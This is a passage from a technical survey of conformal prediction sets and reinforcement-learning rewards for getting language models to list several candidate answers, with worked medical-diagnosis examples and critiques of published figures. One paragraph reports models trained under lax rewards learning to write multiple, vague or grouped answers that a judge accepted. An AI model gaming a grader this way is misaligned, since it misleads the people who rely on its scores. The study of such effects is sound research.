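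The two figures differ because the minimum risk is calculated as if the new question were a hit, while the cutoff rule counts it as a miss. Li and colleagues state their coverage theorem for any α at or above the minimum risk, but no cutoff satisfies their rule when α is between 0.150 and 0.151. This gap hardly matters with 999 calibration questions, but with 19, three of them without a correct response, the minimum risk is 0.15 and the rule requires an α of at least 0.20.

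Ranking the calibration scores gives the same limit. A calibration question whose pool has no correct answer gets an infinite score, which leaves 849 finite scores. A 90% target requires the score at rank 900, which is infinite, and the highest rank with a finite score gives coverage of only 849/1,000. A classifier can handle an infinite threshold by returning every possible answer, but this system can return only the answers in its pool, which has no correct answer for about 15% of questions.

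Li and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six collections of questions, drawing 20 responses to each question. Coverage typically fell short of the target when α was below the minimum risk, and met or nearly met it when α was above. Drawing more responses raised the highest achievable coverage, but each additional response helped less. Changing the reliability score altered the size of the sets but had little effect on coverage.

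The ceiling on coverage can be very low. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, had three small models reword each question five times and answer each version ten times, then grouped the 50 responses by meaning. The tests used six collections of questions, and only two of the 18 combinations of model and collection reached the 90% coverage target. In 16 of the 18, coverage exactly equalled the hit rate, so the sets kept a correct answer wherever the model had produced one.

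| Model | Questions | Pool's hit rate | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AmbigInst | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.811 | 1.82 |
| Ministral-3-8B | AmbigQA | 0.733 | 0.733 | 3.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 0.533 | 0.533 | 1.74 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | SimpleQA | 0.207 | 0.207 | 1.66 |

A small set does not indicate accuracy here. Gemma's sets on SimpleQA averaged 1.66 answers and omitted the correct answer on four questions in five, probably because its 50 responses mostly repeated the same few wrong answers. A larger model raises the ceiling somewhat. With the same sampling budget, the hit rate over all questions was 61.1% for Qwen3-8B and 66.0% for Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters.

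### Coverage when the pool contains a correct answer

A user who cannot get 90% coverage on all questions might accept 90% on the questions whose pool contains a correct answer. Azizi shows that calibrating only on such questions guarantees this, by the usual rank argument. In the case above, 849 calibration questions remain, and the threshold is the score at rank ⌈0.9 × 850⌉ = 765. The sets then contain a correct answer for about 90% of the 85% of questions where one is available, or 76.5% overall. Returning the whole pool would cover 85%. The user also cannot tell which new questions the guarantee applies to.

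*MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the failed questions in the calibration set. It scores an answer as one minus its share of the pool, so a correct answer that the model never produced gets the worst possible score, 1. In the case above, the score at rank 900 comes from one of these missing answers, so the threshold is 1 and the system returns the whole pool, which gives 85% coverage.

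They also split the risk of a miss into two parts. Sampling fails if the pool has no correct answer, which happens with probability f, and selection fails if the threshold removes every correct answer that the pool had. If selection fails at a rate of at most α when sampling has succeeded, then

P(miss) ≤ f + (1 − f)α.

The estimate of f is (m + 1)/(n + 1), which on average is no lower than the true value. With five responses per TriviaQA question, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had an estimated f of 4.9%, so setting α = 0.1 for selection guarantees only 85.6% coverage. A user who wants 90% coverage overall has to set α to about 0.053. In tests with eight models and 500 random splits of TriviaQA, the average miss rate stayed below the bound.

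The sets in those tests had at most five answers because the system drew only five responses. They were larger on hard questions, where the most frequent answer was wrong, than on easy ones. Calibrating only on successful questions shrank the sets, especially on the hard questions, which is the opposite of what a user would want.

The proof for the selection step also assumes that the scores of the reference answers on all calibration questions are exchangeable with the scores of correct sampled answers on new questions where sampling succeeded. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeable questions do not guarantee this. They add a simpler argument for their particular score. Failed calibration questions all score 1, so including them can raise the threshold but never lower it, and each set contains everything that calibration on successful questions alone would have included.

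Azizi tries to predict, from the wording of a question alone, whether the pool will contain a correct answer. A classifier learns this from separate data and selects the questions that look promising, and the system calibrates within that group. Let ρ be the share of selected questions whose pool has no correct answer after all. Coverage in the group then satisfies

1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ.

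The upper limit is the same ceiling as before, applied to the selected group. The lower limit subtracts ρ because a correct answer missing from the pool still has a score, and that score can fall within the threshold even though the answer isn't in the set. If α = 0.1 and one selected question in five has a failed pool, coverage in the group lies between 70% and 80%. Whenever ρ exceeds α, coverage can't meet the target even within the group.

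Azizi tested this on 30 combinations of model and question collection, with four random splits of each. In 42 of these 120 evaluations, the classifier had only one kind of example to learn from or did little better than chance. In the other 78, mean coverage was 0.74 in the selected group and 0.65 over all questions.

Coverage in the selected group was 0.74, which is 16 points below the target of 0.9. By the bound, this means that roughly 16% to 26% of the selected questions had failed pools. The classifier had picked out easier questions, so the two averages describe different populations. The nine-point gain therefore measures how well the classifier sorts questions, and the sets for a given question are not necessarily any better. On PopQA, 19 of 20 evaluations failed a check of whether the group's coverage was close to the target.

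### Answers not yet sampled

A system can use the responses it has drawn so far, rather than the question, to estimate the total probability of the answers it has not seen. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses the Good–Turing estimator, a classical statistical method, to do this. If N₁ answers have appeared exactly once in t samples, the estimated probability that the next sample is a new answer is N₁/t.

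Suppose ten samples for the patient with abdominal pain give appendicitis five times, a kidney stone twice and three other illnesses once each. The unseen probability is then about 3/10. If most samples had repeated earlier answers, the estimate would be lower.

Noorani and colleagues also estimate how much one more sample would reduce this probability. Their estimate is 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice. In the example, only the kidney stone has appeared twice, so another sample would lower the unseen probability by about 2/100. The system stops sampling a question when the expected reduction falls below a cutoff, and saves the remaining budget for other questions. They set the cutoff so that the average number of samples stays within the budget. Both estimates are unreliable after only a few samples. After a single sample, no answer can have appeared twice, so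 the formula gives a reduction of zero.

If the system stops without a correct answer, it can still add an "everything else" label to the set, which stands for every answer it did not sample. A set with this label always counts as covering the correct answer, so any coverage target can be met. But a doctor who receives such a set learns only that the diagnosis could be anything. Noorani and colleagues therefore try to use the label as rarely as possible. Their score always ranks it behind the sampled answers, and lower still when the estimated unseen probability is small.

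On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, their method reached 95% coverage with the label in 16% of sets. They also added the label to Conformal Language Modeling, which was not designed for it, and with the same average number of samples it needed the label in 70% of sets to reach 93%. On SimpleQA, with answers from OpenAI's older GPT-4o, their method gave these results:

| Target | Coverage | Sets with "everything else" | Average number of sampled answers in a set |
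|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 3.47 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 2.89 |
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 1.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 1.70 |

Since every set with the label counts as covered, subtracting the third column from the second gives the share of questions covered by sets without the label. At the 80% target, 60% of questions get a set without the label, and 39% of all questions get one that contains the correct answer. A set without the label therefore contains the correct answer about 65% of the time, compared with 59% at the 60% target. Nearly all of the extra coverage at the higher target comes from the label. Set size falls as the target rises, which is odd because a higher target can only add answers to a set drawn from the same pool. Either the pools or the way of counting must have differed between rows.

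Good–Turing estimates also concern q, while coverage depends on p. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the estimated unseen probability is zero. Azizi tested how well the estimate detects pools without a correct answer. Given one pool with a correct answer and one without, the estimate ranked them correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector trained on examples reached 78%.

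Calibration preserves coverage even when the estimate is this poor, but the system then has to use the label very often. In Azizi's test with a 90% target, the calibration rule of Noorani and colleagues, without its adaptive sampling, put the label on 85% of questions. The trained detector put it on 46% and still had 92% coverage. The rule probably used the label so often because confident but wrong pools give the label the worst possible score, so once more than a tenth of questions have such pools, the threshold must rise until nearly every set includes it.

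### Correct according to the matcher

All these methods need a matcher, a rule that decides whether a response agrees with the answer key. In the MiRD experiments, Hu and colleagues used two kinds. One accepts a response if a model rates its similarity to the reference above a threshold. The other asks a model whether either text implies the other and rejects the response if they contradict each other. The choice changes how often sampling appears to fail. These are the failure rates for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA:

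| Matcher | 5 responses | 20 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5 | 1.07% | 0.44% |
| Similarity above 0.6 | 4.86% | 2.35% |
| Similarity above 0.7 | 13.49% | 7.57% |
| Implication | 17.79% | 10.73% |

The model and the questions are the same in every row. With 20 responses, a user could promise 90% coverage at any of the three similarity thresholds, but not with the implication test. With five responses, the user could promise it at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6, but not at 0.7. By comparison, switching from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion-parameter one cut the failure rate under the implication test from 10.73% to 4.50% with 20 responses.

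The guarantee therefore covers whatever the matcher accepts. In one of the X-ray examples from Quach and colleagues, the system stopped after three reports because the matcher had accepted the third, which placed scarring in the right lung. They say the scarring was in the left. The matcher compares reports on 14 medical labels, none of which distinguishes left from right. However, the method that highlights reliable sentences did not highlight this finding.

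Suppose that for a share e of questions, the matcher accepts something in the set although nothing in it is correct. True coverage is then at least 1 − α − e. With a 90% target and e = 0.05, that is at least 85%. An overly strict matcher is safer. Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee carries over to real correctness if the matcher never accepts a wrong answer, however many right ones it rejects. On TriviaQA they require an exact match with a listed answer, ignoring case, articles and punctuation. If the key for the author of *Lord of the Flies* lists only "Golding", then "William Golding" counts as a miss. Such rejections lower the apparent hit rate and make the sets larger than they need to be.

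Checking only the responses that a matcher rejects can make the guarantee look better than it is. Azizi had a language model review responses that the automatic rules had rejected, but not all the ones they had accepted. This can recover correct answers whose rejection lowered coverage, but it leaves many wrongly accepted answers that inflate coverage.

How responses are grouped by meaning seems to matter less than how they are matched to the answer key. Noorani and colleagues compared four ways of grouping on TriviaQA, from averaged word vectors to a language model that judges whether one answer implies another. With an 80% target, coverage stayed between 80% and 82%, and 42% to 44% of sets included the "everything else" label. Calibration can compensate for the changes that poor grouping makes to the estimated probabilities, but not for wrong verdicts on the calibration answers, because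 it calibrates to those verdicts.

Quach and colleagues consider real users the most reliable judges of whether a response is acceptable, but collecting their verdicts for a whole calibration set is often expensive. Estimating e takes less work, since experts need to check only a random sample of the sets that the matcher accepted. If they find no correct answer in 10 of 200 sampled sets, about 5% of the accepted sets are false successes, and the user can lower the promised coverage accordingly.

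## Training a model to list its K most likely answers

The methods in the last section use a calibrated threshold to decide how many sampled answers to return. A doctor who wants exactly three diagnoses for every patient needs only the three most likely ones, so the system doesn't need a threshold. To find them, it can rank possible answers by the model's probability q, sample the model many times and keep the most frequent answers, or use a model that has learned to write K distinct answers in one response.

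### Ranking, counting and writing a list

Ranking by q is easy for a classifier, which has a probability for every label. A language model's probabilities belong to wordings, and an answer with many wordings splits its probability among them. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the patient with abdominal pain:

| Illness | Wordings and their probabilities | Total q |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | "acute appendicitis" 0.22, "appendicitis" 0.18, "inflamed appendix" 0.10 | 0.50 |
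| Kidney stone | "kidney stone" 0.12, "nephrolithiasis" 0.10, "renal calculus" 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Ovarian cyst | "ovarian cyst" 0.14 | 0.14 |

The three most likely wordings are "acute appendicitis", "appendicitis" and "ovarian cyst". A list of these three covers only two illnesses and omits a kidney stone, which is more than twice as likely as a cyst.

Counting samples has the same flaw if the system counts exact wordings, since "ovarian cyst" usually comes up more often than any single name for a kidney stone. Grouping the samples by meaning before counting them fixes this. But it takes many samples, and a model whose probability has become too concentrated on one answer rarely produces the others. If q is 0.98 for appendicitis and 0.01 for a kidney stone, fifty samples will include no kidney stone 60% of the time.

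When a model writes all K answers in one response, it can use the earlier answers as context and avoid repeating them. Users can request such a list in a prompt, without training the model. As Puri and colleagues note, *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) found that asking a model to enumerate answers can make them more diverse. But a model that can write different answers will not necessarily choose the most likely ones. Training can reward it for choosing them.

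### A reward for the whole list

*Escaping the Mode* (Puri et al., ICML 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to write lists of answers. The prompt asks for exactly K distinct answers and tells the model to think about why each could be right or wrong. The model writes 32 responses to each training question, and a program scores each response by comparing its answers with the answer key. A variant of GRPO, a standard training algorithm, then makes the responses that scored above the average for that question more likely.

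Ordinary training of this kind gives a response 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The multi-answer reward is the number of correct answers in the list:

R = 1[a₁ is correct] + … + 1[a_K is correct],

where each term is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If two answers in the list are the same, the whole response gets zero. Without this rule, repetition would pay. If appendicitis has a probability of 0.6, writing it three times would earn 1.8 on average, while three different diagnoses can earn at most 1 when only one is correct.

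The average of each term is the probability that the answer is correct, and averages add up even when the answers are related. The expected reward is therefore

E[R] = p(a₁|x) + … + p(a_K|x).

Replacing a listed answer with a more likely one from outside the list always raises this sum, so the best list holds the K answers with the highest p. When a question has only one correct answer, R is either 0 or 1, and its average is the probability that the list contains that answer, so training on R directly optimizes the hit rate, or pass@K. The best list of three has a hit rate of 98% on the easy artificial questions from the first section and 75% on the hard ones.

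When a question can have several correct answers, the sum is the expected number of correct answers in the list, and the list that maximises it may not have the highest hit rate. Suppose a blood count and a urinalysis are both appropriate for the same 60% of patients, and an ultrasound is appropriate for the other 40%. With K = 2, a list of the blood count and the urinalysis averages 1.2 correct answers but includes no appropriate test for 40% of patients. Replacing the urinalysis with the ultrasound lowers the average to 1.0, but the list then includes an appropriate test for every patient.

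Programming tasks have a similar problem, because two versions of the same program usually pass or fail together. A model can maximise the expected count by writing its most reliable program in three slightly different ways, which hardly improves the chance that at least one works. The rule against duplicates doesn't prevent this, because it only blocks identical answers.

### Adding stated confidences

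In a second version of the method, the model also writes a confidence c beside each answer, and the reward subtracts the average Brier score over the list. By the formula from the first section, answer i then contributes on average

pᵢ − [(cᵢ − pᵢ)² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / K.

The best confidence is cᵢ = pᵢ, which leaves pᵢ − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. One might worry that the penalty would change which answers are worth listing. On its own, the Brier score favours absurd answers, because a broken toe with a confidence of 0 costs nothing, while a kidney stone with a probability of 0.3 costs 0.21 even when its confidence is exactly right. But the reward for correct answers outweighs this. With K = 3, an answer with p = 0.6 contributes 0.52, one with p = 0.3 contributes 0.23, one with p = 0.1 contributes 0.07, and an absurd one contributes nothing. In general, the contribution has the slope

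1 − (1 − 2p)/K = (K − 1 + 2p)/K,

which is positive for every p above zero. The best list therefore still holds the K most likely answers.

Listing the K most likely answers earns the most even if the model never learns to state good confidences. For any fixed c, an answer's contribution equals p(K − 1 + 2c)/K − c²/K, which also rises with p when K is 2 or more. A model that always wrote 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would still earn the most by listing the three most likely answers, with the most likely first. But if the Brier penalty were weighted more than K times as heavily as it is here, the model would earn more by listing an answer that is certain to be wrong than one that is very unlikely to be right.

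### Whose probabilities the list follows

Puri and colleagues write that their models learn to output the K most likely answers from p(y|x). The reward checks answers against the key and never uses the model's own distribution, called q here, so p is not q. A reader could confuse the two because the paper also describes a model as encoding a distribution over answers.

Suppose that before training, the model has q = 0.70 for an ovarian cyst, 0.20 for appendicitis and 0.05 for a kidney stone. Among patients with this record, the actual proportions are p = 0.60 for appendicitis, 0.30 for a kidney stone and 0.04 for a cyst. Listing the top two answers by q, the cyst and appendicitis, gives an average reward of 0.64. Listing the top two by p, appendicitis and a kidney stone, gives 0.90, so training rewards the better list even though the model started with a different order.

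The model can rank answers by p only as far as its knowledge allows. If it can't distinguish two kinds of patient, it will write the same list for both, and can at best rank illnesses by their average frequency across the two. It also learns whatever definition of correctness is used to grade its answers. On DDXPlus, the medical dataset, Puri and colleagues require an exact match with the name in the answer key, so a correct diagnosis under another name gets no credit.

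Listing the K most likely answers maximizes the reward, but training may not teach a model to do this, because the model is rewarded only for lists it actually writes. If a correct but unusual diagnosis appears in 1% of its responses, there is only a 28% chance that at least one of the 32 responses to a question includes it. The models saw each training question once, so they had to learn about such diagnoses mostly from similar patients. The method also lacks a step like conformal calibration, which would let the user know how often the finished lists contain the correct answer.

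### Rewarding separate samples

Most work on pass@K training uses K separate responses instead of one list. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives the usual reward, which is 1 if at least one of the K responses is correct and 0 otherwise. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Tang and colleagues first trained models on this objective by reinforcement learning. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) extended it to graded scores, where a set earns the score of its best response. It argues that rewarding the best response instead of the average one keeps the outputs diverse, so the model solves more problems.

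Samples drawn independently can repeat an answer, though, which wastes a place on the list. Suppose a patient has appendicitis with probability 0.6 and a kidney stone with probability 0.4, and the system may give two answers.

| What training rewards | Best strategy | Chance that the two answers include the right one |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Always answer appendicitis | 0.60 |
| At least one correct answer in two separate samples | Answer appendicitis 60% of the time, a kidney stone 40% | 0.76 |
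| Correct answers in a list of two distinct answers | List both | 1.00 |

The middle figure is 0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²). Separate samples can at best vary at random, and here the second repeats the first 52% of the time.

*Poly-EPO* (2026) gives a set of separate samples one shared reward, but the model still generates each sample without seeing the others. ParaGator, a system from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), rewards its separate candidates for pass@k and trains the same model to combine them into one final answer. The user therefore receives a single answer rather than a list of candidates.

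A model can lose diversity while its most likely answer stays about as accurate. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared models trained on mathematics with and without replay, in which the model practises again on solutions it has already found. The accuracy of the most likely answer was about the same in both cases. But one training method, Dr.GRPO, had greatly reduced pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct, and replay restored much of the loss. Majority-vote accuracy changed far less. A benchmark that checks only one answer per question would therefore have missed most of the difference.

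### What classification theory says about top-K lists

For classifiers, researchers have worked out which training losses lead to the best top-K list. The top-k loss is 1 if the correct label is missing from the k labels with the highest scores, and 0 otherwise. Yang and Koyejo (2019), in *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses*, prove that the average loss is lowest when the k highest-scoring labels are the k labels with the highest p. According to Cortes and colleagues, any other list raises the average loss by the difference between the best list's total probability and its own. On the artificial hard question, the third answer has probability 0.20 and the fifth has 0.10, so listing the answers ranked 1, 2 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 3 lowers the hit rate by ten percentage points.

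A classifier can't learn from the top-k loss directly, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the list unchanged, so the loss doesn't show which way to adjust them. Developers instead minimise a smoother substitute, which needs to be consistent, meaning that minimising it also minimises the top-k loss.

Cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models on text, is consistent. The loss is −log q for the correct label, and its average is lowest when q equals p, which puts the labels in the right order for every k. Cortes and colleagues also bound how much imperfect training can lower the hit rate. If the cross-entropy is within a small amount ε of its minimum, the hit rate is within about k√(2ε) of the best possible, which is about four percentage points when k = 3 and ε = 0.0001. This simple bound assumes that the model can represent the best solution, and Yang and Koyejo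 show that cross-entropy can fail when the model is restricted to linear functions.

Hinge losses penalise a model unless the correct label outscores its rivals by a margin, and several designed for top-k lists are not consistent. Yang and Koyejo give an example with k = 2 and eleven labels, two with a probability of 1/8 each and nine with 1/12 each. The best list contains the two most likely labels and has a hit rate of 25%, but giving every label the same score minimises the loss. If those two labels' scores are raised by a small amount a above the rest, the loss falls by a/2 when one of them is correct (probability 1/4) and rises by a when another label is correct (probability 3/4). The loss rises by 5a/8 on average, so training removes the advantage that would put them on the list. With all scores tied, the classifier might list any two labels, and two of the less likely ones have a hit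 rate of only 17%.

This does not rule out every hinge loss. Yang and Koyejo constructed a consistent one that isn't convex, which can make it hard to minimise, and conjectured that no convex piecewise-linear loss would be consistent. *Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates for Top-k Classification and Variants* (2022) then presented a convex piecewise-linear loss that is. Cortes and colleagues object that such losses are too hard to compute and optimise efficiently, although the 2022 paper reports training linear models with its loss on artificial data. Cortes and colleagues also prove guarantees for hinge losses that force the scores to sum to zero.

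For language models, the cross-entropy result suggests that a model that has only been pretrained should already rank answers well, once the system adds up the probabilities of each answer's different wordings. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that q tracks p in such models. Later training for single correct answers pushes q towards 1 for the top answer, and so no longer rewards ranking the others correctly. Training the model to list answers may partly restore its earlier ranking.

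### Results on three datasets

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write lists of three answers. They used DDXPlus, MBPP (a set of short Python tasks), and a modified version of HotPotQA. HotPotQA's questions require combining information from two paragraphs, and the modified version removes one or both of them. Each question has one correct answer, but the model often can't determine it from the text that remains.

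They compared the list-trained model with a model that had trained on single answers and gave three separate responses. As a control, they also asked this single-answer model for a list of three, and did the same with a model that had no extra training. These are the results without stated confidences:

| Dataset | Training | How it gives three answers | Correct answers | First-answer accuracy | Tokens |
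|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Single answers | Separate samples | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| DDXPlus | Single answers | List | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| DDXPlus | None | List | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1,131 |
| DDXPlus | Lists | List | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| HotPotQA | Single answers | Separate samples | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| HotPotQA | Single answers | List | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
| HotPotQA | None | List | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1,265 |
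| HotPotQA | Lists | List | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| MBPP | Single answers | Separate samples | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| MBPP | Single answers | List | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
| MBPP | None | List | 0.91 | 0.34 | 665 |
| MBPP | Lists | List | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

For separate samples, first-answer accuracy refers to one of the three chosen at random.

On DDXPlus, the correct-answer figure rises from 0.62 to 0.79, and first-answer accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.42. The control separates the effect of the list format from that of the training by asking the single-answer model for a list. This alone raises the correct-answer figure to 0.67, nearly a third of the gain, and accounts for all of the loss in first-answer accuracy and almost all of the reduction in tokens. List training adds the remaining 0.12 without further reducing first-answer accuracy.

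Prompting was less reliable in the version with stated confidences. The single-answer model scored 0.65 with separate samples but 0.49 when asked for a list, and its first-answer accuracy dropped from 0.55 to 0.32. The list-trained model scored 0.77, with a first-answer accuracy of 0.43.

On MBPP, prompting for a list improved the first answer but not the number of correct programs, and it used more tokens. List training raised first-answer accuracy from the single-answer baseline of 0.29 to 0.49 with less than half the tokens. That baseline seems weak, since the model without extra training reached 0.34 when asked for a list, but the gain over 0.34 is still large at 15 points.

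A single list uses fewer tokens than separate responses, which often repeat the same reasoning even when they end in different answers. But the list can take longer to generate, a limitation that Puri and colleagues acknowledge. On DDXPlus, the list took 677 tokens in sequence, while the three separate responses averaged about 400 tokens each, and a system can generate them in parallel.

They also drew 30 answers per DDXPlus question from each model, as 30 separate responses or ten lists of three. The lists contained more distinct correct diagnoses, and about eight distinct diagnoses overall on average, compared with four from the separate responses. List training therefore also gives the conformal methods of the last section a better pool to choose from, although they would have to treat each list as one draw because the answers within it depend on one another.

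### Problems with the correct-answer figures

As the first section noted, Puri and colleagues give a formula for shares, but their MBPP figures must be counts. The DDXPlus figure is also more plausible as a count of correct answers per list. If 79% of the listed diagnoses were correct, the accuracies of the three positions would add up to 2.37, and with the first at 0.42, the other two would have to average about 98%. If both columns use the same answer key, the lists probably contain 0.79 correct diagnoses on average, or about one in four of those listed.

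The appendix doesn't fit this reading. It reports results for models trained with different values of K, tested on 5,000 DDXPlus questions:

| K | Printed figure | Printed figure times K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 3.10 |

According to the main text, the number of correct answers per list rises with K, so the falling figures in the appendix must be the share of answers that are correct. But that would mean a list of three contains 2.04 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.79 in the main results. No single definition fits both figures, so the actual number is uncertain. The trend within the appendix is more trustworthy. Each extra place on the list adds about half a correct diagnosis, with no sign of levelling off by K = 5.

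That is plausible because the answer keys are long. In one printed case, a 61-year-old man coughs up blood and has a fever and chest pain, and nine conditions count as correct. The list-trained model gave pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis. Only the last two are in the key, so the list has two correct answers even though its first answer counts as wrong.

The HotPotQA baseline has a different problem. Each question has one correct answer, so the number of correct answers in a list of distinct answers equals the list's hit rate. The table gives a hit rate of 0.17 for three samples and an accuracy of 0.19 for one picked from them at random, but the hit rate can't be lower than the accuracy. It is safer to compare the trained model with the single-answer model asked for a list, where training raises the hit rate from 0.23 to 0.27.

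### Order and length

The reward used by Puri and colleagues ignores the order of the list. They found that the model tends to put its most likely answer first anyway, although the version without confidences doesn't reward this. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) tried a reward that depends on order. A correct answer earns 1 if it is first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. If three diagnoses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, listing them in that order earns 0.72 on average, and the reverse order earns 0.52. The count reward gives 1 for either order.

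The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model from the same family as Qwen3, trained on medical exam questions with the options removed. Besides the rank reward, the experiments tested two others. One gives credit for a correct answer anywhere in the list. The other is a version of the rank reward in which another language model judges whether two wordings mean the same thing. The trained model set the length of its own lists.

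| Reward | Lists with a correct answer, exact match | Lists with a correct answer, model judge | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Correct answer anywhere | 22% | 57% | 5.9 |
| Rank, exact match | 21% | 62% | 17.0 |
| Rank, model judge | 15% | 61% | 4.5 |

The large gap between the two ways of matching shows that a reward based on exact match gives no credit for many correct answers that are worded differently. All three rewards increased the share of lists with a correct answer, but part of the increase must come from longer lists. Adding an answer to the end of a list never lowers any of these rewards and sometimes raises them, so the best strategy is to keep adding answers. Several other models trained with the two exact-match rewards produced lists that averaged more than 700 items, perhaps partly because the models fell into repetition.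 Fixing K prevents lists from growing this long.

Another way to control length is to make it part of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a higher reward when the correct diagnosis comes earlier and when the list is shorter. *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning* (2026) trains models on questions with several correct answers and reports better exact-set accuracy, which requires the model to give all the correct answers and no others.

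Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that training models to list answers made them worse at giving a single answer. Judged accuracy on single-answer prompts fell from 43% before training to between 19% and 30% afterwards. In training for single answers, the reward checked only whether the correct text appeared somewhere in the response, so the model learned to write several answers instead of one. A simplified judging prompt caused a similar problem, as the model learned to write vague or grouped answers that the judge accepted.

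### Does the reward encourage different answers?

The nearest thing to a replication comes from a group that includes several of the same researchers. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, ran the multi-answer method with lists of three on four new tasks. Answers there earn graded scores, for example for finding some of the right paragraphs. The table shows the average score of the best of three answers:

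| Task | Single-answer training | List training, summed reward | List training, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions over several paragraphs) | 0.711 | 0.599 | 0.742 |
| ToolRL (calling software functions) | 0.921 | 0.861 | 0.897 |
| Maze (finding a route) | 0.432 | 0.420 | 0.512 |
| EUREQA (chains of deductions) | 0.212 | 0.210 | 0.213 |

With the original summed reward, list training never beat single-answer training at three answers. With more attempts, it did better on EUREQA, where its best of 30 answers scored 0.267 compared with 0.236 for single-answer training. It still did worse on MuSiQue, scoring 0.633 compared with 0.728.

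The comparison is somewhat unfair to lists. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues pooled the answers from ten lists and drew three at random, so the three usually came from different lists and could repeat one another, whereas a user would get one complete list. But this doesn't explain why the new reward did better, since they tested it the same way.

They explain that writing answers in sequence lets the model diversify but gives it little reason to. Under a summed reward, the same kind of high-scoring answer is the best choice for every place on the list, as with the three versions of one program. Their new reward keeps the parts of an answer's score separate, draws random weights for them, and rewards the list only for its best answer under each set of weights. A second answer then adds to the reward only if it beats the first under some of those weights.

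When an answer is simply right or wrong, there is only one score, and rewarding the best answer means giving a reward of 1 if any answer on the list is correct. On single-answer questions, this is the same as counting correct answers. On multi-answer questions, it would favour a list with the blood count and the ultrasound over one with the blood count and the urinalysis. That is the better choice for a doctor who needs one appropriate test, but not for one who wants to see every appropriate test.

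## A fixed number of answers or a fixed rate of coverage

In the artificial case from the first section, a system receives easy and hard questions equally often and assigns every answer its true probability p. With one answer per question, it is right 60% of the time. Suppose the user will read an average of two answers per question. A top-2 list contains the correct answer to 95% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. Returning one answer to easy questions and three to hard ones also averages two per question, but covers 90% of the easy questions and 75% of the hard ones, or 82.5% overall.

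| Average number of answers | Coverage of a top-K list | Best variable sizes (easy, hard) | Coverage with variable sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 1, 1 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 1, 3 | 0.825 |
| 3 | 0.865 | 1, 5 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 3, 5 | 0.990 |

A fixed list needs K = 4 to reach 90% coverage, because three answers cover only 86.5% of questions. Sets of one answer for easy questions and four for hard ones also reach 90%, with an average of 2.5 answers per question. Part of this difference arises because K must be a whole number. But a system that returned four answers to a random 41% of questions and three to the rest would reach 90% with an average of 3.4, still almost one more per question than the variable-size sets.

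### One cutoff for all questions

The sets of one and three come from a single cutoff, since the system returns every answer whose p is above 0.15. Such a cutoff gives the smallest average set for a given coverage, as the section on conformal prediction explained. Wang and colleagues credit this result to Sadinle and colleagues (2019). Lorieul, Joly and Shasha (2021), in *Classification Under Ambiguity*, approach the problem from the other end. They fix the average number of answers, which they call average-K classification, and look for the sets with the fewest misses. The solution is again a cutoff λ on p. Any other sets with the same average size miss more often, by

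average of Σ |p(y|x) − λ|, over the answers y that belong to one of the two sets but not the other.

For the top-2 list, the cutoff λ is 0.15. On easy questions, the list includes an answer with p = 0.05, which is 0.10 below the cutoff. On hard questions, it omits an answer with p = 0.20, which is 0.05 above the cutoff. The average of these two differences is 0.075, which equals the gap between 82.5% and 75%.

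One can also read λ as the burden of listing one more answer, relative to the harm of missing the correct one. Suppose a doctor must run a separate test for each diagnosis on the list, and considers missing the correct diagnosis as bad as running eight tests. A diagnosis is then worth listing if its probability is above 1/8, or 0.125. For the artificial questions, this threshold gives one answer on easy questions and four on hard ones. A doctor with this trade-off therefore has no reason to want the same number of diagnoses for every patient.

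### When a variable size gains nothing

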